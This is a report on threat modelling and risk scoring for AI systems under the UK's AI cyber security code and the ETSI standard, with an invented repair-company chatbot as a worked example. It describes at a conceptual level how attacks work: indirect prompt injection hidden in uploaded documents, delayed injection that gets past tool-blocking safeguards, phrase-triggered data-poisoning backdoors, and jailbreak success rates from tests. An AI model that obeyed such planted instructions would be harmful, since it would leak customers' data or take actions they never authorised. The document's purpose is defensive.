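# Threat modelling and risk management for AI systems under the UK's AI cyber security code

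## What the UK code requires, and how the requirement changed

Threat modelling means working out, from a description of a system, who could attack it, how, and what to do about it. Engineers have long done this for ordinary software, and on 31 January 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) made it part of the government's guidance on AI. DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has thirteen principles, ranging from staff training to the disposal of old data and models. Principle 3, "Evaluate the threats and manage the risks to your AI system", covers threat modelling and the decisions that follow from it.

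### Threats, risks and attacks

Suppose a shop puts a chatbot on its website and connects it to the order database. The shop first describes the system, in which customers type questions, the model reads order records and product pages, and its answers go back to the customers. Someone at the shop then asks what an attacker could do at each point. The threats might include a customer persuading the chatbot to show another customer's address, or a supplier hiding instructions in a product page.

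A list of threats doesn't show which matter most, and no shop can deal with all of them. A risk is a threat weighed by how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Managing risks means rating them, choosing safeguards, called controls, and deciding whether the risk that remains, called residual risk, is tolerable. One control would be to let the chatbot look up only the orders of the customer who has logged in. DSIT separates threat modelling from risk assessment less clearly in the code's glossary, where threat modelling means to "identify and address" threats and risk assessment means identifying, analysing and mitigating them.

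AI systems face the same attacks as all other software, such as the use of stolen passwords. They also face attacks that work through the model or its training data, and five of these matter most for Principle 3.

- Data poisoning means corrupting training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. A fraudster who slips mislabelled payments into a bank's training data could teach its fraud detector that a certain pattern of theft is normal.
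- Evasion means crafting an input that makes a trained model give a wrong answer. Here the fraudster leaves the training data alone and adjusts the size and timing of payments until the detector lets them through.
- Model inversion means inferring sensitive facts about the training data from a model's outputs. An attacker might query a face recognition system again and again until the answers yield a likeness of someone in the training photographs.
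- Membership inference means finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with one disease, learning that a neighbour's record was in the set gives away the neighbour's diagnosis.
- Prompt injection means feeding a language model text that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. It is "indirect" when the text arrives inside a document, email or web page. A job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the screening model to rank it first.

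The code's glossary defines data poisoning and model inversion but not the other three. *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* defines evasion and prompt injection. DSIT commissioned the guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos, and published it alongside the code.

### A voluntary code with requirements in it

The code is voluntary, but DSIT expects any organisation that adheres to it to meet at least the provisions that use the word "shall". Provisions that use "should" are recommendations. DSIT set out this expectation in its *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), which answered comments on the draft code. Some respondents wanted the government to make the requirements mandatory immediately, but DSIT declined and focused on developing an international standard instead.

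Principle 3 applies mainly to Developers, which create or adapt an AI model or system, and System Operators, which embed or deploy one in their infrastructure. A bank that retrains an open model and deploys it in its own infrastructure is both. DSIT added "adapting" to the definition of a Developer after the consultation, with open-source models in mind, so a firm that only adapts someone else's model now has a Developer's duties. Academics who build systems purely for research fall outside the code, and vendors who sell models without developing or deploying them usually do too.

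*A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, DSIT's May 2024 consultation containing the draft code, limited the work to security risks to AI and excluded those that stem from AI. The code therefore covers a criminal who sends an email to hijack a company's AI assistant, which falls under Principle 3, but not one who uses a chatbot to write convincing scam emails. DSIT kept this scope after the consultation and turned down requests to add ethics, bias and safety.

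### From the draft to the published text

The draft grew out of the *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in November 2023 with its American counterpart and other partners. Under draft provision 3.1, DSIT printed an extract from the guidelines suggesting that threat modelling could consider the effects on users and wider society if an AI component fails or an attacker compromises it. The modelling could also cover both AI-specific and traditional attacks, and the full range of outputs the component might produce, including the worst cases. The published principle omits the extract. In the guide's entry for provision 3.1, Sotiropoulos keeps the effects on stakeholders and the mix of attacks, but not the range of outputs.

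DSIT took comments from 15 May to 9 August 2024 and received 123 responses. Of the 106 respondents who answered the question on Principle 3, 84% supported including it, 9% opposed it and 7% did not know. Support for the twelve draft principles ranged from 83% to 90%, so Principle 3 was near the bottom, though a few different answers would have changed its rank. Respondents were judging whether such a principle belonged in the code, and had seen only the draft wording. Their most common comment suggested new provisions. The draft principle had nine provisions, and the published one has seven.

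| Subject | Draft, May 2024 | Published code, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Model the threats to your system | Evaluate the threats and manage the risks to your AI system |
| Analysis | 3.1: Developers and System Operators shall model threats as part of risk management | 3.1: they shall analyse threats and manage security risks; threat modelling should include regular reviews and address AI-specific attacks |
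| Settings | 3.1.1: risk management shall address risks from new settings | 3.1.1: threat modelling and risk management shall address risks from new or updated settings |
| Attackers' motives and routes | 3.1.2: Developers shall create a document listing them | No provision |
| Extra functions | 3.1.3: Developers shall manage the risks of models with multiple functions | 3.1.2: Developers shall manage the security risks of superfluous functions |
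| Data protection | 3.2: data controllers should conduct an impact assessment when necessary | No provision |
| Threats that Developers cannot resolve | 3.3: System Operators and End-users shall hear of them | 3.2: System Operators shall hear of them and shall tell End-users; the message should cover risks, impacts and actions |
| Outside parties responsible for risks | 3.4: System Operators should obtain assurance from them | 3.3: the same |
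| Controls | 3.5: System Operators should seek to apply them | 3.1.3: System Operators shall apply them |
| Remaining risk | 3.6: Developers and System Operators should accept that some will remain, and keep monitoring | 3.4: they should keep monitoring; a "higher level of risk" will remain |

The last two rows differ from the government's own account, in which DSIT reports that draft 3.5 became 3.4 and changed to a "shall", and that draft 3.6 became 3.1.3. The published code has the two new numbers the other way round. Organisations follow the code, not DSIT's account, so applying controls is a requirement and continuous monitoring is still a recommendation.

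DSIT changed the title because respondents pointed out that managing risks is a key part of the design phase. The change is smaller than it looks because the draft already placed threat modelling inside risk management.

The removal of draft provision 3.1.2 matters more. It would have required every Developer to record why and how someone might attack the system, which would also have given outsiders something to inspect. DSIT removed it to avoid making the code too prescriptive and said it had incorporated the provision in the implementation guide, but the guide covers only part of it. In the entries for Principle 3, Sotiropoulos advises organisations to document each threat, its likelihood, its severity and the measures against it, but the entries do not list attackers' motives. The likelihood of an attack depends heavily on motive. For example, far more people would gain from fooling a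 bank's fraud detector than from fooling a tool that sorts holiday photographs. The guide is also not binding, since an organisation can meet the code's provisions by other means.

Principle 2 still requires some documentation. Under provision 2.1, an organisation deciding whether to create an AI system shall document the security risks and its strategies for mitigating them. This record covers only that initial decision, and it need not identify potential attackers.

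DSIT gave a similar reason for keeping the rest of the code short. It decided against adding sub-provisions partly because, it said, "a majority" found the existing detail sufficient. Of the 107 respondents, 45% agreed that it was sufficient, which was the largest group but not a majority, while 32% disagreed and 23% were unsure. Even among those who agreed, the most common comment was a request for more detail.

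By contrast, dropping the data protection impact assessment, an assessment of how a use of personal data could affect the people concerned, makes little difference. Respondents objected to data protection rules appearing in the principle at all, and DSIT agreed. The legal duty exists with or without the code, and the code's opening pages still point readers to the data protection regulator's guidance.

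The duty on System Operators to apply controls became firmer, changing from "should seek to apply" in the draft to "shall apply" in the final version. The rest of the sentence softens this, because operators choose controls based on "a range of considerations", including cost and their own corporate risk tolerance. A company with a high risk tolerance could apply very few controls and still conform. However, the provision does not allow an operator to find a risk and then make no decision about it.

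The provision on unresolved threats changed in substance as well as wording. Under the draft, both operators and users were to be told about a threat that a Developer could not fix. Now the Developer must tell the operator, and the operator must tell users. For example, a model provider that knows it cannot reliably stop indirect prompt injection must tell the firm that builds an email assistant on the model, so that the firm can include the threat in its own threat model. The firm must then tell the assistant's users. The code only recommends how much detail to give them.

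### What provision 3.1 leaves optional

The first sentence of Provision 3.1 is a requirement that Developers and System Operators "shall analyse threats and manage security risks". The second only recommends that the threat model cover AI-specific attacks and be reviewed regularly. Read alone, the provision would let a company consider stolen passwords and unpatched servers, ignore all threats specific to AI, and claim to have met the requirement.

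A company that meets every "shall" in the code will still need to model AI-specific threats, because of Principle 2. Under provision 2.2, Developers and System Operators shall ensure that their systems are built to withstand "adversarial AI attacks". The glossary defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, which covers both evasion and prompt injection. It is hard to see how an organisation could build a system to withstand attacks it had never analysed. Under provision 2.4, anyone using an external component shall also assess its AI-specific risks.

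Provision 3.1 gives data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference as examples of AI-specific attacks. Poisoning corrupts training data, and the other two extract information about it. These examples are a sensible place to start for a hospital training a model on patient records, but a company that runs a chatbot on a bought-in model has more reason to worry about prompt injection. The provision lists neither prompt injection nor evasion. Omitting prompt injection is odd, because DSIT names its indirect form in the code's introduction as one of the things that set AI apart from other software. The draft code came closer in a note under provision 3.1.2, since deleted, which mentioned attackers who poison data that might later be "sent to" the model. That is roughly how indirect prompt injection works.

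The words "such as" make the list illustrative, and Sotiropoulos includes prompt injection and evasion among the most common threats. But a hurried team may still treat the three named attacks as a checklist, which would be the wrong one for many of the systems that companies now deploy.

The code has a similar gap in timing. Provision 3.1.1 requires fresh threat modelling when someone introduces or updates a setting, at any stage of the system's life. If researchers publish a new attack but nothing in the system has changed, the only prompts to reopen the threat model are regular reviews and monitoring, which the code recommends but does not require. Sotiropoulos uses "regularly" to mean anything from continuous or daily action for high-risk systems to quarterly or annual action for low-risk systems.

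Two smaller edits also affect the meaning. The draft required Developers to manage the risks of models with "multiple functionality", which would describe almost any modern general-purpose model. The published provision 3.1.2 concerns functions that the system does not need, such as a model's ability to read images in a product that handles only text. The draft also referred to "a level of risk" remaining after controls, which the final text changed to "a higher level". DSIT does not state what this level is higher than. The most likely comparison is with conventional software, in which case DSIT is warning that good controls will provide less safety for AI systems than security teams are used to.

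### The European standard

DSIT intended the code from the start as the basis for an international standard, and took it to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). ETSI first published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. It then adopted the document as a full European Standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting ones.

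ETSI carried Principle 3 into its standard almost word for word. "Your AI system" became "the AI system", and provision 3.1 became 5.1.3-1. The split between "shall" and "should" is the same, and so are the three named attacks. ETSI added notes explaining that a Developer can be a "provider", and a System Operator a "deployer", under the EU's AI Act. It also made explicit that conformance does not require using the publications cited beside each principle, which for Principle 3 include the public catalogues of attacks.

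ETSI's standard also repeats a contradiction in the code. Both define threat modelling as something done during a system's "design and development phases", but the provision on changed settings requires it at any stage of the lifecycle. The provision must take precedence, because otherwise it would not apply to systems already in use. The standard partly reconciles the two by saying that Developers should treat a major update as a new version of the model, which returns the system to development. But changing a setting on a live chatbot is not a major update, so the definition would be better without the reference to design and development phases.

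It is less clear how an outsider would verify any of this. Sotiropoulos left conformity out of the guide on the ground that standards bodies have their own process for it. ETSI addresses it in a separate document, TS 104 216, which the European Standard describes in one sentence as guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems against its provisions. In January 2026, the trade association techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* described that document as still in development. Neither description specifies what evidence an assessor should look for under Principle 3. This matters because "shall analyse threats" requires an activity but no output. If draft provision 3.1.2 had been kept, an assessor could at least have asked to see a document.

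When ETSI announced the standard, it promised a further, more detailed report on generative AI, TR 104 159, covering deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright. Apart from confidentiality, these topics mostly concern what generative AI produces, and prompt injection is again not listed by name.

On the web page that hosts the code, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), DSIT committed to updating the code and its guide to mirror the ETSI standard. In January 2026 techUK expected this "soon", but in mid-May 2026 the page still listed no updates since the original publication. The delay makes little difference for Principle 3, because the code and the standard agree closely on it.

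The government is also seeking to change the law. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, tabled on 19 October 2026, that would help the government learn how AI cyber security incidents happen. The amendment's stated aim is to protect against "AI-enabled" risks, so it may deal largely with attacks that use AI, which the code does not cover.

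DSIT proposed in the consultation to monitor how far organisations adopt the principles, but the code's web page gives no figures on uptake. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Aligning AI and Cybersecurity*, an account of a workshop on the code, reports that many organisations already deploying AI had little awareness of AI-specific security risks or lacked the technical capacity to assess them. This is an impression from a workshop and a consultation, and it does not show how many organisations follow the code. But a company that does not know an attack exists will not include it in a threat model, and provision 3.1 names only three attacks.

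## Describing the system and finding the threats

The Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling LLMs* (2026) lists the four questions that security consultant Adam Shostack uses for threat modelling: what the team is building, how it could go wrong, how the team will respond, and whether the work was good enough. Finding threats means answering the first two. For provision 3.1, Sotiropoulos advises organisations to map how data moves through the system and then look for traditional and AI-specific threats. To find these threats, he suggests combining a general method, such as STRIDE, with a public catalogue of attacks on AI.

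### Drawing the system

A data flow diagram shows a system's processes, its data stores, the outside parties that deal with it and the data that moves between them. Shostack points out in *PHANTOM-B* (2026) that a language model needs no new symbols. It appears as another process or outside party.

Take, purely as an illustration, an invented repair company with a customer chatbot. Like the chatbot in Sotiropoulos's guide, it relies on an outside provider's language model. It also summarises documents and books visits, two functions that the guide discusses separately. The diagram would contain these flows:

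- Customers log in to the company's website, type questions and upload documents such as quotes and warranties.
- The chatbot application combines the company's standing instructions, the conversation and the text of any document, and sends all of it to the provider's model.
- The model returns either an answer for the customer or a request to use the booking tool.
- The booking tool reads and changes a database of names, addresses, visit times and visit notes.

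The company then marks the trust boundaries, the lines where data passes from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. One runs between the customer's browser and the website, a second between the company and the model provider, and a third between the chatbot application and the booking database.

A first diagram will probably leave out the people who write the documents that customers upload. For example, a rival firm that emails a customer a quote never connects to the repair company's system, but its text reaches the model when the customer uploads the quote. The diagram should show these writers as an outside party, and the company should trust them less than its customers, who have at least logged in.

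How much the diagram should include also depends on who runs the model. The Shostack + Friends Blog's *Strategy for threat modeling AI* distinguishes between organisations that train a model, those that operate someone else's, and those that call one over the internet. The repair company only calls one, so it can't inspect the training data. A bank that retrains an open model for fraud detection must include the training data and the development machines, as Sotiropoulos advises. He also tells chatbot teams to include functions they don't use, so the diagram should show a route for images if the provider's model accepts them.

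### Asking what could go wrong

With the diagram finished, the company takes each element in turn and asks how someone could attack it. STRIDE, a checklist that engineers have used for more than 25 years, gives them six kinds of threat to consider:

- Spoofing is pretending to be someone else, for example by logging in with another customer's password.
- Tampering is changing data without permission, such as the notes for a visit.
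- Repudiation is denying an action when no record can settle the matter. A customer might say that the chatbot cancelled a visit unasked, and the company might have no log of the request.
- Information disclosure is revealing data to the wrong person, such as another customer's address.
- Denial of service is making the system unusable, perhaps by uploading enormous documents until the chatbot stalls.
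- Elevation of privilege is gaining powers that the attacker should not have. A customer might get the chatbot to waive a fee that only a manager can waive.

Not every kind suits every element. A process can suffer all six, while a flow of data cannot deny having done something.

Checking an AI system against the STRIDE checklist uncovers many threats, because most of the system is ordinary software. Researchers have also extended the checklist to cover the model itself. For example, *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* adapts STRIDE to consider conventional attacks and attacks on the language model together.

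### Where STRIDE strains

The repair company would like a trust boundary at the model's input, between its own instructions and the text of an uploaded quote. In a database, programmers can enforce such a boundary by sending the command and the customer's data separately, but a language model receives instructions and data in one stretch of text. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre explains that the model may mistake an attacker's words for trusted instructions. Shostack calls prompt injection "currently unsolvable" for this reason. He especially criticises defences that ask the model to judge whether its own input is safe.

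The company can draw the boundary, but nothing in the model enforces it. A better place for it is between the model's output and anything that output can affect. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, recommends testing a system's boundaries with the model treated as an untrusted user. For the repair company, that means treating the model's request to cancel a visit as if the author of the quote had sent it. The booking tool then has to check the customer's rights itself, however reasonable the request looks.

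A data flow diagram also doesn't show how much time may pass before data causes harm. An attacker who poisons training data can teach a model to misbehave only when a certain phrase appears, perhaps months later and in a different company's product. Shostack, citing research from October 2025, says this takes roughly 250 documents across a wide range of model sizes. An analyst using STRIDE would list this as tampering with the training data, but only if the diagram included that data. The repair company has no training data to include, but it can still consider the provider's training practices when it chooses a model.

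Prompt injection can also be delayed. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI, describes attackers who tell a model to wait for a later message before acting. Some AI agents (models that can act through software tools) block certain tools during a conversation turn that contains untrusted text, but an instruction that waits for the next turn can get around this safeguard. So a team should trace each piece of outside text from where it enters the system through every place the system stores it.

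Evasion fits badly for a different reason. A fraudster who evades a bank's detector uses a real account and sends real data. The detector gives the wrong answer even though no one has broken into anything. A team could call this tampering, but the word would not lead many people to think of evasion. Someone has to know about the attack already, and the catalogues exist to provide that knowledge.

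### The catalogues

| Catalogue | How it sorts attacks | Edition | Size | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | By the attacker's aim at each stage and the method used | July 2026 release | 16 tactics, 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques | Tracing how an attack could unfold |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | As a ranked list of risks | 2025 edition, published November 2024 | 10 entries | A first check of a product that uses a language model |
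| NIST AI 100-2 | By the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge | 2025 edition, published March 2025 | More than 100 pages | Exact terms, and attacks on models that a team trains itself |

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve, such as getting into a system or stealing data, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Fourteen of ATLAS's sixteen tactics have counterparts in ATT&CK. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* explains that the other two cover the access an attacker has to a model and the preparation of an attack on it. This layout is useful for working out what an attacker might do next. MITRE (2026) used it to map attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and to find the techniques attackers most depend on.

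ATLAS also has case studies of real attacks and of demonstrations by security teams. EC-Council, a training body, counts 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) values ATLAS mainly as a shared vocabulary. It has found that teams without one overlook security risks or reduce them to a tick-box exercise.

ATLAS's size is a drawback, and it is growing. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in September 2025, and by August 2026 Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026) listed the figures in the table. MITRE now issues a release every month, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). A company that reviews its threat model quarterly, as Sotiropoulos allows for lower-risk systems, will have about three new releases to consider each time, so it should record which one it used.

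ATLAS also covers threats that the UK code does not. One example is phishing with deepfakes, which uses AI against people and falls outside Principle 3. MITRE labels that technique "Enterprise", but gives the same label to ordinary attacks on websites, which the code does cover. A team therefore can't filter out that label without also losing relevant entries.

The OWASP list is far shorter. Prompt injection comes first, sensitive information disclosure second and supply-chain weaknesses third. Excessive agency, giving a model more power to act than it needs, is sixth. A small team can read the whole list in an afternoon but will find little in it about evading a fraud detector. The ranking covers language model applications in general, and Shostack objects in *Why PHANTOM-B?* that a team can't learn from any general list how its own design will fail.

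OWASP also publishes a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025, which covers AI agents. Its first entry is the hijacking of an agent's goals, according to a note hosted by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. The repair company's chatbot can change bookings, so both this list and the Top 10 for language models apply to it. The OWASP AI Exchange is a longer reference that pairs threats with controls. Sotiropoulos recommends it for the fraud detector, where the Top 10 for language models is least useful.

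NIST AI 100-2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates predictive AI, such as a fraud detector, from generative AI. It then classifies attacks by what the attacker wants, what they can control and how much they know about the model. A team that works out these three things for each threat will have most of the record of attackers' motives and routes that DSIT dropped from the draft code. Sotiropoulos's guide links to the 2023 edition, so readers should look for the newer one.

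### One attack in three catalogues

All three catalogues cover indirect prompt injection and describe the same basic attack, but they disagree about what kind of thing it is.

ATLAS lists indirect prompt injection as a technique for gaining a foothold or targeting a user. Separate entries cover what the attacker does next, such as operating the model's tools. OWASP treats it as one variety of its top-ranked risk. In one of its examples, a user asks a model to summarise a web page, and hidden instructions make the model insert an image link that leaks the conversation. OWASP also includes accidents. In another example, a company hides an instruction in a job advert to catch applications written by AI, and an applicant unknowingly triggers it. ATLAS does not cover that case because every entry involves an adversary. NIST defines the attack by the attacker's ability to control a resource that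 the model reads, then divides it by the attacker's goal.

ATLAS splits the attack across several entries, depending on how the malicious text arrives. Instructions in a company's own records come under one technique, instructions on an attacker's website may come under another, and a tool that deliberately returns malicious text comes under a third. Two analysts could therefore code the same incident differently. OWASP's single entry avoids that problem but is much less help in tracing the attack through a particular system. NIST's categories are precise, but they do not show a developer where to look in a design.

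MITRE also keeps a separate catalogue of defences, D3FEND, but its page for this technique, *Indirect*, does not yet link the attack to any of the digital objects that D3FEND uses to connect attacks with defences. Only the diagram, not a catalogue, can show that a rival's quote reaches the repair company's model.

### A general method or a new one

Sotiropoulos advises giving teams a standard template based on STRIDE or PASTA (a longer method that works through simulated attacks) and filling it with threats from ATLAS or the AI Exchange. Small organisations can use ready-made templates in free drawing tools. Combining the method with a separate threat catalogue covers the whole system, including the website and passwords, and lets a team switch to a newer catalogue without learning a new method.

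It is also slow. Teams that work through a catalogue often rediscover threats they had already found with STRIDE, according to the Shostack + Friends Blog, or produce findings that nobody can act on. Two newer methods are meant to shorten the work.

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, the unsafe use of tools and interference with a model's reasoning. It also automates the analysis by having three models that can read images each list the threats in a system diagram, then using a language model to merge the lists. The extra category is a useful reminder, but a team still needs a catalogue to know which threats belong in it. Software that reads a diagram will also struggle to find a threat from someone the diagram omits, such as the person who wrote the quote. Bandara and colleagues trained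 their models on about 1,200 computer-generated records, which are probably tidier than the diagrams companies draw.

Shostack released PHANTOM-B, a checklist small enough for a wallet card, in July 2026 and presented it at the Black Hat security conference that August. Its eight items are prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphization (treating the model as a person), non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases. Shostack says a team can apply it in under an hour. He intends it for the parts of a system around the language model, and STRIDE still applies to the whole system.

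About half of those prompts concern wrong, unfair or unexplained answers more than attacks, and DSIT declined to cover bias in the code. PHANTOM-B also leaves out threats to organisations that train language models, so it would not be enough for many Developers. In his comparison, Shostack rates it easier to learn and use than ATLAS. That is plausible for a list of eight items, but he designed the method and sells threat modelling training.

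For most organisations the guide's combination remains the better basis, because the new methods either depend on STRIDE or extend it. The team can sensibly use a short list such as PHANTOM-B or the OWASP Top 10 for a first pass over the model, then follow up the threats that look serious in ATLAS without reading all of its entries. None of these methods makes up for a poor diagram. Shostack describes a student who thought a diagram made by a language model was "pretty good" although it had no trust boundaries.

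### Threats to the repair company's chatbot

For the invented repair company, this approach might produce the following list, which is illustrative and far from complete. The maturity ratings come from ATLAS, in which "feasible" means a technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a realistic test, and "realized" means attackers have used it in a real incident.

| Threat | STRIDE | ATLAS entry and maturity | OWASP entry |
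|---|---|---|---|
| A quote contains hidden instructions, which the model follows while summarising it | Tampering | Indirect prompt injection, AML.T0051.001 (demonstrated) | LLM01, Prompt Injection |
| An attacker uses the chatbot to cancel or move a customer's visit | Elevation of privilege | AI Agent Tool Invocation, AML.T0053 (demonstrated) | LLM06, Excessive Agency |
| A customer gets the chatbot to look up someone else's booking | Information disclosure | Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools, AML.T0085.001 (demonstrated) | LLM02, Sensitive Information Disclosure |
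| The chatbot puts a customer's details into a booking message that goes to an outsider | Information disclosure | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, AML.T0086 (realized) | LLM02, Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| Someone plants instructions in the visit notes, and the model reads them weeks later | Tampering | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, AML.T0099 (feasible) | LLM01, Prompt Injection |
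| An attacker breaks in through an ordinary flaw in the website | Elevation of privilege | Exploit Public-Facing Application, AML.T0049 (realized) | None |

In NIST's taxonomy, the threats to customers' details are attacks on privacy and the changed bookings are an attack on integrity. Neither the taxonomy nor the OWASP list covers the flaw in the website, so a company that used only those two would miss it, even though it is the most conventional of the six attacks.

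The STRIDE labels are debatable. Hidden instructions in a quote could count as elevation of privilege as easily as tampering. The choice of label matters little, provided that the team has written the threat down.

The maturity ratings need more care. MITRE added a filter so that users could separate mature threats from emerging ones, and a busy team might keep only those marked "realized". That would keep the website flaw and the leaked customer details but remove the hidden instructions, a likely cause of the leak. MITRE's own entry on leaks through tools names prompt injection as a way to cause them.

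The table omits poisoning of the provider's model because the repair company's diagram contains nothing to examine for that threat. The company can only ask the provider what it does to prevent poisoning, and the threat model should record both the question and the reply.

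## Rating the risks, choosing controls and passing on what remains

The repair company now has a list of threats but no order in which to deal with them. Most risk assessment methods combine likelihood and harm in a formula, according to CyBOK's *Risk Management & Governance* (2021), part of a reference work on cyber security. The usual formula is R = L × I, where L and I are scores for likelihood and impact.

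### Scoring from 1 to 5

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) adapts both scales to AI systems. Likelihood depends on how hard an attack is to carry out. It is 1 if the attack takes significant resources and no public tools exist for it, as with corrupting a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). It is 5 if automated tools let almost anyone carry out the attack, as with typing a malicious prompt. Impact runs from 1, for slightly worse answers, to 5, for a leak of personal data or a complete bypass of the model's safety rules.

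A score of 20 or more is critical, 12 to 19 is high, 6 to 11 is medium, and 5 or less is low. Of the 25 possible combinations of likelihood and impact, three are critical and ten are low. The lowest likelihood combined with the highest impact (1 × 5) is low, so an attack that corrupts the weights and removes every safety rule is rated low if it gets the lowest likelihood score.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried the method on one chatbot, which answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. It was built on the open model Llama-3-8b and ran in an isolated sandbox with no real users' data. They assembled 50 adversarial prompts, ten for each of five kinds of attack, and ran each three times. They counted an attack as successful if the chatbot strayed from its task, revealed its standing instructions or produced prohibited content.

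Attacks succeeded 80% of the time, and the risk scored 4 × 5 = 20, or critical. The researchers then stripped markup from the documents the chatbot retrieved and put tags around each email to mark it as a customer's text. The success rate fell to 15%, so they lowered the likelihood from 4 to 2, which cut the score to 10, or medium.

But an attacker can try more than once. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten tries would be 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%, the same as the chance of success in a single try before the fix.

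Real attempts are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The 80% figure for the Llama chatbot is therefore probably too high, but a single-attempt rate still badly understates the danger from a persistent attacker.

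The new likelihood score is also hard to justify. The scale measures the skill and resources an attack needs, whereas the researchers measured how often attacks worked. Finding a prompt that still works may now take more skill, but they did not test that. If the likelihood stayed at 4, the risk would still be critical.

The cause of the improvement is also unclear. The researchers describe both fixes as applying to retrieved text, yet the success rate of direct jailbreaks, which a user types in, fell from 70% to 10%. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that they tested only one model in one sandbox and that different analysts might give different scores.

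### What the scores can bear

Risk ratings are ranks, like finishing places in a race, so a likelihood of 4 is not twice a likelihood of 2. Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that multiplying ranks has no mathematical meaning, so halving a score from 20 to 10 doesn't mean that the risk has halved.

Scoring can even put risks in the wrong order. Krisper repeats an example from Anthony Cox, a leading critic of risk matrices (the grids that turn two ratings into one). One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks ten pounds once a week. An American military standard would rate the first leak medium and the second high, although the first machine loses 52.5 pounds a week.

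The same thing can happen with the *STRIDE-AI* bands. Suppose each step up the likelihood scale means an attack happens ten times as often, and each step up the impact scale means it costs ten times as much. A threat scored 1 × 5 would then cause ten times the expected loss of one scored 2 × 3, but the first would be rated low (5) and the second medium (6).

Defenders of risk matrices accept much of this. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, replies that a matrix is meant to show relative priority, and that it rarely matters whether a serious risk is third or fourth on the list. He says most of the flaws appear only when people use a matrix in isolation, and that it needs precise descriptions of each risk, clear definitions of each score and a separate comparison of costs and benefits. Talbot, who helped build a commercial risk assessment tool, also says that adding the two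 scores would set the same priorities as multiplying them, but adding can change the order. It ranks the 1 × 5 threat, with a score of 6, above the 2 × 3 threat, with a score of 5, while multiplying ranks them the other way round.

Krisper would replace matrices with estimates of frequency and loss, given as ranges with probabilities. That is better in principle, but few organisations have enough data on attacks against AI to do it well. Labelling the scales with real quantities is a reasonable compromise, because "about once a month" is harder to misread than "likely". The New Zealand government's *Using risk scales and matrices for your organisation* suggests defining the ends of the impact scale first, by writing down the largest credible impact and the smallest one of concern.

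Switching to an established scoring system doesn't solve the problem. Security teams commonly rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw's severity out of 10. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) applies CVSS 3.1 to a healthcare system and finds that quite different attacks on language models get similar exploitability scores. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) reports a similar result for jailbreaks, most of which are rated equally severe. A team can use such scores to separate urgent threats from minor ones, but should not read much into small differences.

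### The same attack in different settings

A threat's impact, and therefore its score, depends on what the system does. In his advice on provision 3.1.3, Sotiropoulos rates indirect prompt injection high for a chatbot used in recruitment and low for one that summarises internal documents. A job applicant has an obvious reason to hide instructions in a CV, and the result could decide who gets an interview. Fewer outsiders can plant text in internal documents, and a bad summary usually does less harm.

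The low rating assumes that the documents contain only internal text and that the summariser has no access to tools. However, a staff report may quote a supplier's email, and the summariser may later gain access to tools. The company should record such assumptions beside the score, so that someone notices when they stop being true.

Likelihood also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A company that used the coding result to assess a different product could badly underestimate the likelihood of a successful attack.

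### Controls for the repair company

The scores below are illustrative and use the *STRIDE-AI* scales.

| Threat | Score before | Control | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer gets the chatbot to look up someone else's booking | 5 × 5 = 25, critical | Fewer permissions: the booking tool returns only the records of the customer who has logged in | 2 × 5 = 10, medium |
| Hidden instructions in a quote make the chatbot cancel a visit | 4 × 3 = 12, high | Human approval: the customer confirms every change on a separate page | 2 × 3 = 6, medium |
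| An image carries hidden instructions past checks designed for text | 3 × 3 = 9, medium | Unused function switched off: the application rejects images | No score, because the route is closed |

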